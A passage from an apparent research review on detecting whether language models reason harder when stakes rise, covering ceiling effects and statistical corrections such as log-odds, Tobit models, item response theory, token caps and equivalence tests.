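Developers can also penalize extra reasoning during training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training reward included a deduction for each reasoning token but no hard limit on length. The size of the deduction depended on an effort number. A simple model of the training reward predicts that the preferred length rises roughly linearly with this number. *e1* (2025) used a related method and found that both token count and accuracy generally rose with the effort value in the prompt.

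A model trained in this way may stop early even when the experimenter doesn't penalize token use, because stopping at that point earned the most reward in training. In the section two equation, it behaves as if the cost of a token were above zero. This makes an effort ceiling less likely at moderate settings. It could also explain unused effort like that in the block experiment. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short.

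This training doesn't necessarily make a model responsive to stakes. A maximiser would treat a tenfold cut in the token penalty the same as a tenfold rise in the reward. But these methods link the penalty to an effort number, and a model can learn to follow that number without learning to think longer when a question matters more.

If the experimenter starts at a moderate numeric effort setting, raising it can serve as a positive control instead of urging the model to try harder. If the model then reasons for longer and gives better answers, that is evidence that neither its effort nor its score was already at ceiling.

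A model that learns to respond to a price or budget in one task may not do so in another, though. Wang and Xu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ball game, which cut its share of first-appearance claims from 74% to 6%. The change carried over to coins in a treasure chest and arrows in a quiver, but not to mathematics problems, where the trained model claimed types about as hastily as the untrained one. Experimenters therefore need to check that a model responds to the price or budget on the same kind of task they use to vary the stakes.

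## Statistical corrections for ceilings and their limits

Harder problems and token budgets require a new experiment. A researcher who already has flat scores from an easy test can instead try to correct for the ceiling in the analysis, using one of several methods from psychology and economics. Each method relies on assumptions about how scores would vary without the ceiling, and some of those assumptions fit language models badly.

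### Percentage points and odds

Suppose that higher stakes raise a model's accuracy from 98% to 99% on easy questions and from 60% to 75.2% on medium ones. In percentage points, the second rise is 15 times as large. But the odds of a right answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, roughly double in both cases, from 49 to 99 on the easy questions and from 1.5 to 3 on the medium ones. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds:

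log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the accuracy. Both rises equal 0.70 in log-odds, which grow without limit as p approaches 100%.

The new scale doesn't make the rise on easy questions any easier to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers at each level of stakes. That is about 2,300 for the rise from 98% to 99% and about 145 for the rise from 60% to 75.2%. Scores near 98% vary less by chance, which helps, but the noise is only about four times smaller while the difference is 15 times smaller. The factor 7.85 is the square of 2.8. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) applies the same rule when it takes 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect a comparison can reliably detect.

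A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so average scores can't always be converted to log-odds. Logistic regression avoids this problem by estimating the change in log-odds from the individual right and wrong answers, provided some are wrong. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, simulated many kinds of data with ceilings and floors. In their simulations, standard tests generally worked best on transformed data, but only if the transformation suited how the scores bunched near the limit.

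### Interactions that depend on the scale

The choice of scale also affects the interaction between stakes and difficulty, which earlier sections used as evidence of a response to stakes. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem with an imaginary memory experiment. People remember more in one condition than in another, and the gap is wider after 20 seconds than after five. Measured by how often they answer correctly, people forget faster in the second condition. But the experimenter wants to know about the quality of their memories, and Loftus drew four possible curves linking that quality to correct answers. With the same data, two curves preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

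The same thing happens with the two rises in accuracy above.

| Scale | Easy questions, 98% to 99% | Medium questions, 60% to 75.2% | Where stakes seem to matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1 | 15.2 | Medium questions |
| Log-odds | 0.70 | 0.70 | No difference |
| Halvings of the error rate | 1.0 | 0.7 | Easy questions |

The last row uses the natural scale for the exponential curve in the second section, where a fixed number of extra tokens halves the remaining errors. If both kinds of question had a ceiling of 100% and a k of 0.001, the model would have used 693 more tokens on each easy question and 478 more on each medium one. If medium questions took twice as many tokens for the same progress, it would have used 956 more on each of them. Accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which of these happened.

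Some patterns hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. If higher stakes raise accuracy on medium questions and lower it on easy ones, no such change of scale can make the two effects equal. If accuracy is the same at every level of stakes, it remains equal across those levels on every such scale. Loftus assumes that no true accuracy is exactly 0% or 100%. A ceiling produces a wide gap between stakes levels on medium questions and a narrow one on easy questions. Loftus considers this kind of pattern uninterpretable when the curve flattens towards the top. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, include right-or-wrong outcomes and scales with ceilings among the cases where an interaction can appear or disappear with the scale.

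An experiment with three levels of difficulty and three of stakes allows a further check, which Loftus takes from measurement theory. If some scale removes the interaction, each score on that scale is the sum of an effect of difficulty and an effect of stakes. Then, if easy questions at middle stakes score higher than medium questions at high stakes, and medium questions at low stakes score higher than hard questions at middle stakes, easy questions at low stakes must score higher than hard questions at high stakes. In one of Loftus's examples, the first two conditions hold but the last comparison is 50% against 55%, so no scale can remove that interaction. The check is useful only when the difficulty levels are close together. With accuracies of about 97%, 60% and 5%, the easier questions score higher in every comparison regardless of stakes.

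A better solution is to convert accuracy into the quantity of interest, the number of tokens the model uses. An experimenter can measure accuracy at several token counts in a pilot, then estimate how many extra tokens each rise in accuracy represents. If the model's provider reports token counts, it is simpler to use those directly.

### The Tobit model

The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, treats a score at the ceiling as a lower bound. It assumes that each participant has a true score y\*, which may lie above the highest score the test can record, b. The recorded score is y\* when y\* is below b, and b otherwise. If the true scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of a score at the ceiling is

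1 − Φ((b − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A computer program finds the values of μ and σ that best explain both the scores below the ceiling and the number of scores at it. In effect, it uses the visible part of the bell curve to estimate the hidden part.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, tested this method on simulated data in which each person took a test twice. With 100 people and a medium-sized improvement, an ordinary t-test underestimated the improvement by 15% when 10% of the first scores were at the ceiling, and by 39% when 30% were. When the second set of true scores was also more spread out than the first, the underestimates grew to 44% and 72%. The Tobit estimates were within 1% of the truth in all these cases.

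Ignoring a ceiling can also create an effect where there is none. In simulations of 100 people whose second scores were more spread out than their first but truly no better on average, the ordinary test gave a significant difference 18% of the time when 10% of first scores were at the ceiling, and 46% of the time when 30% were. With a wider spread, more of the best scores would fall above the ceiling but are recorded at it, which lowers the average. If high stakes made a model's work more variable but no better on average, a ceiling could make the work look worse.

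Wang and Li drew the true scores from bell curves, so the Tobit model's main assumption was correct by design. But in *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of health questionnaires, the basic Tobit model did not correct analyses of how much patients' scores had changed, and a more elaborate version did so only under specific assumptions. The study recommends choosing a questionnaire without a ceiling, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

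The Tobit model makes most sense when a score above the maximum would be meaningful. Wang and Li reanalysed an experiment in which 96 young adults tried to recall 12 words on several occasions. On the two occasions they compared, 33% and 42% of participants recalled all 12. The ordinary estimate of improvement was 0.18 words (p = 0.094), and the Tobit estimate was 0.38 (p = 0.045). Someone who recalls all 12 words might well recall a thirteenth from a longer list. Wang and Li distinguish this case from one in which a participant has reached the limit of their ability, where the top score is a true value and needs no correction.

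The Tobit model is a poor fit for benchmark accuracy because it assumes that true values can exceed the measured maximum, and no AI model can have a true accuracy above 100%. Šimkovic and Träuble use measurement theory to distinguish two kinds of maximum. Speed approaches that of light in smaller and smaller steps without reaching it, whereas the reading on the kitchen scale in the first section rises normally up to five kilograms and then stops. The Tobit model is designed for limits like the scale's, but accuracy approaches 100% more like a speed approaching that of light.

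Researchers may disagree about a ceiling even after trying several corrections. Šimkovic and Träuble recount a dispute over a 2008 study by Schnall, in which people who had seen words about cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no difference, which Schnall attributed to a ceiling because many participants in the replication had given the highest rating. Other researchers repeated the analysis without the extreme ratings, with a test based on ranks and with a Tobit model, and still found no significant effect. One of them simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and calculated that the replication would have had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Researchers could do the same when an AI's measured behavior doesn't change with the stakes, by simulating a plausible response to stakes and checking how often the ceiling would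 have hidden it.

### Token counts at a cap

A token cap is much closer to the kitchen scale, because a response cut off at 4,000 tokens would usually have continued to some greater length that could have been measured. For example, suppose that without a cap the median response is 2,000 tokens at low stakes and 4,000 at high stakes, and that the natural logarithms of the token counts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. A cap of 4,000 tokens would then cut off 16% of responses at low stakes and half at high stakes.

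| What the experimenter compares | Low stakes | High stakes | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without a cap | 2,555 | 5,110 | 100% |
| Average, counting capped responses as 4,000 | 2,213 | 3,237 | 46% |
| Average, leaving out capped responses | 1,871 | 2,473 | 32% |
| Length that 40% of responses fall below | 1,675 | 3,350 | 100% |

A Tobit model fitted to the logarithms of response length would recover the doubling, because the logarithms follow normal distributions in this example. The comparison in the last row recovers it without assuming normal distributions, because the cap affects only responses longer than those compared.

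Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, developed a fuller method for language models. They collected 278,700 responses from ten models to competition mathematics problems, capping each response at 4,096 tokens. In three responses to one problem, the same model gave a correct answer after 1,478 tokens, a wrong answer after 3,032, and no answer before the cap. For each token count, their method separately estimates the rates at which unfinished responses end with right and wrong answers. Together, these rates give the chance that a response will be right, wrong or unfinished at any budget up to the cap.

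Only 3.4% of the responses reached the cap, but the share varied widely between models. On the problems that Jiang and colleagues set aside for evaluation, Qwen3.5 9B reached the cap in 1,350 of 13,870 responses (9.7%) and gave a wrong answer in 285. If higher stakes made such a model reason for longer, more of its responses could reach the cap, which would lower its score. The token limit in Belotti and colleagues' bonus experiment could have the same effect.

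All these methods assume that the cap does not affect a response until the response reaches it. That is reasonable for Jiang and colleagues' data, because their prompts contained only the problem and an instruction to reason step by step. It is less reasonable when the experimenter tells the model about the cap. A model that knows about a 4,000-token cap may plan around it and finish at 3,800 tokens, just as the small search agents in the previous section tended to wait for their last permitted action. Tobit regression would treat 3,800 tokens as the length the model would have chosen without a cap, and would underestimate the effort it was willing to make.

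A response that reaches the token cap doesn't always reflect high effort. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, ran three models 30 times on each of 500 mathematics problems with a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 of the 45,000 responses reached the cap, and 25 of those ended in exact repetition. Treating those 25 as efforts of at least 65,536 tokens would count a malfunction as effort.

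The experimenter also needs to know which tokens count towards the cap. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The cap included Gemini 3.1 Pro's hidden reasoning but not Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent's, and some of Grok's responses finished normally after more than 20,000 tokens.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare people who answered different questions, estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question together. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a right answer is

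P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, so P is 50% when they are equal. The discrimination a determines how sharply P rises with ability. To analyse a stakes experiment, a researcher can replace θ with θ + δ in the high-stakes condition and estimate δ from all the questions together. Higher stakes then raise the log-odds of a correct answer to each question by a·δ. If a is 1, a δ of 0.70 raises P from 98% to 99% on an easy question and from 60% to 75% on a medium one.

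Hofmann and colleagues use this formula for language models, and measure how much an answer reveals about ability by its Fisher information:

I = a²·P(1 − P)

Information is highest when P is 50%, where it equals 0.25a². At 98% it is only 0.0196a², so it takes about 13 answers at that level to learn as much about δ as from one answer at 50%. The formula correctly gives little weight to questions near the ceiling, but it doesn't make them more informative.

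Chen's results show that only a small part of a benchmark may be informative. Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a small reasoning model, answered correctly 96.1% of the time. It solved 433 of the 500 problems in all 30 runs and never solved two. It averaged about 73% on the other 65, which provided nearly all the information about whether it could do better.

Using a single δ assumes that higher stakes affect scores in the same way as greater ability. This is doubtful because a more capable model may know more facts, and extra effort doesn't add facts. On a test that mixes recall with reasoning, stakes may affect only the reasoning questions. A researcher can allow for this by estimating a separate δ for questions where extra reasoning helped in a pilot.

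Values of a and b usually come from many other models' results, but a question that is hard for most models may be easy for the one in the experiment. If that model has answered each question many times at low stakes, the researcher can instead estimate its starting log-odds on each question from those answers.

Wrongly marked questions need another adjustment, because no amount of ability will produce a perfect score on them. A four-parameter version adds a lower limit c, for lucky guesses, and an upper limit d:

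P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Land and Bikel (2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*) fitted an item response model with an upper limit, d, to the answers of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks. A low d means that even very strong models rarely match the official answer, which may be because the answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous or no model can solve it. Estimates of d tended to jump to 0 or 1, so they compared how well each value explained the answers. Of the 200 questions this test flagged most strongly, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to a check by GPT-5.4 that drew on several strong models' judgments.

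On many of these questions, stronger models matched the official answer less often than weaker ones. A model that worked harder at high stakes could lose marks on them, and those losses could cancel out its gains elsewhere. Removing such questions before the experiment is therefore better than correcting for them later.

Random marking errors reduce the information further. Suppose a program rejects 3% of right answers because of their formatting, which makes d 0.97. A question that the model truly gets right 98% of the time then gives about one thirty-second as much information as an accurately marked question that it gets right 50% of the time. Without the marking errors, the fraction would be about one thirteenth. The four-parameter formula accounts for the errors, but the researcher still needs more answers.

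### Repeated runs on the same questions

The sample sizes above assume independent answers. Experimenters often run a model many times on a small set of questions, which measures its performance on those questions precisely but reveals less about other questions.

Suppose an experimenter runs each of 20 questions 100 times at low stakes and 100 times at high stakes, and the model is right about 60% of the time. The true effect of the stakes varies from question to question with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, perhaps because the wording of the prompt helps on some questions and distracts on others. If the experimenter treats all 4,000 answers as independent, the margin of error for the average effect is about three points. If the result is meant to apply to questions of this type in general, the margin is more than five points. Running each question 1,000 times per condition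 would still leave a margin of more than four points. Using 200 questions with ten runs of each per condition would produce the same 4,000 answers but reduce the margin to about 3.3 points.

One remedy is to resample whole questions when estimating uncertainty. A program draws many random samples of questions with replacement, keeps all the answers to each question together, and recalculates the result for each sample. Jiang and colleagues did this with their token data.

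*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of the limits of extended reasoning, shows how comparing runs instead of questions can mislead. Three runs of the same tests gave such similar results that the difference between two conditions was more than 30 standard deviations for every model. The paper warns against treating this as an ordinary effect size, because the runs differed only through small variations on the provider's servers. It recommends comparing each question's result across the conditions, though its own records didn't allow this for all the tests. McNemar's test makes this comparison by counting how many questions changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Questions with the same result in both conditions, including all those at the ceiling, don't affect the test.

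### Testing whether a result is really flat

A small experiment can miss a real effect, so a flat result alone doesn't show that the stakes make no difference. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that before researchers can claim an effect is negligible, they must decide the largest effect they would consider too small to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the result passes if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen margin.

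In Zhou and Ackerman's panda experiment, the 90% interval for the win rate of preferred outcomes runs from about 49.2% to 53.2%, assuming the published 95% interval is symmetrical. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points around 50%, but would narrowly fail with a margin of three.

The margin therefore needs a justification from outside the data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of three points on a 100-point quality scale, because this was about a fifth of the usual spread of scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. It compared scores for the same passages in both conditions, which removes variation between passages. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of five points, which was also the smallest effect that would have counted as evidence of a preference. According to the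 paper, passing the test was compatible with an effect of about that size.

Some researchers report the smallest margin that their data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, did this because even a trivial difference could be significant with more than 11,000 paired trials. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gives an example with 128 observations, in which the estimated effect was −0.09 standard deviations and the smallest passing margin was 0.17, so larger effects were unlikely. But the paper cautions that a margin taken from the data does not show that effects within it are too small to matter.

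A ceiling makes an equivalence test misleadingly easy to pass. If a model scores 98% at low stakes, its score can't rise by more than two points, so a test with a five-point margin can detect only a decline. In simulations by Šimkovic and Träuble, ceilings biased the outcomes of both equivalence tests and ordinary tests. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied equivalence tests, with a main margin of five points, to all 28 pairs among eight models at the ceiling of its measure. Passing such a test shows that two models' scores are close, but the models may differ in ways the measure can't detect.

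Setting the margin in log-odds removes this false advantage. If the margin is 0.70 and there is no true effect, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,800 independent answers per condition at 98% accuracy and about 150 at 60% accuracy.

A positive control can show whether an equivalence test is sensitive enough. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of directing text to different parts of a language model. Under its main equivalence margin, five similar methods were equivalent in all ten pairings, while a sixth method of a different kind performed detectably better and fell outside the margin. In a stakes experiment, an instruction to try harder could serve the same purpose as the sixth method.

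### When every answer is right

None of these methods can recover a response to stakes from questions that the model always answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 200 out of 200 independent answers right at low stakes and again at high stakes. Its true error rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5% in each condition. On the log-odds scale, that range has no upper end, so higher stakes could have helped by any amount. A Tobit model cannot estimate the bell curve without scores below the ceiling. In item response theory, any value of δ fits the data perfectly if θ is high enough. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions from their analysis because every generative model had given the same answer, in most cases the right one.

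A researcher can estimate δ from such data by assuming in advance which values are plausible, but the estimate will mostly reflect that assumption. More runs help only if the model sometimes makes mistakes. Detecting a fall in the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 takes about 47,000 independent answers at each level of stakes.

The text of the right answers may still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took questions that the strongest earlier models had all solved and collected newer models' correct responses to them. A judging model compared these responses in pairs, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well the newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was 5.3 times lower than when they assumed every new model was as able as the average earlier one. Predictions based on simple features,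 such as response length, did not do significantly better than that assumption.

These comparisons are a new measurement rather than a correction to the old scores. Across earlier periods, they did no better than the simple assumption in four of ten tests in mathematics and science, and they underestimated the first reasoning models. An experimenter could have a judge compare correct responses written at low and high stakes in the same way. But the judge might just prefer a more earnest style, so the experimenter would first need to show that the judge's preferences predict better performance on harder questions.
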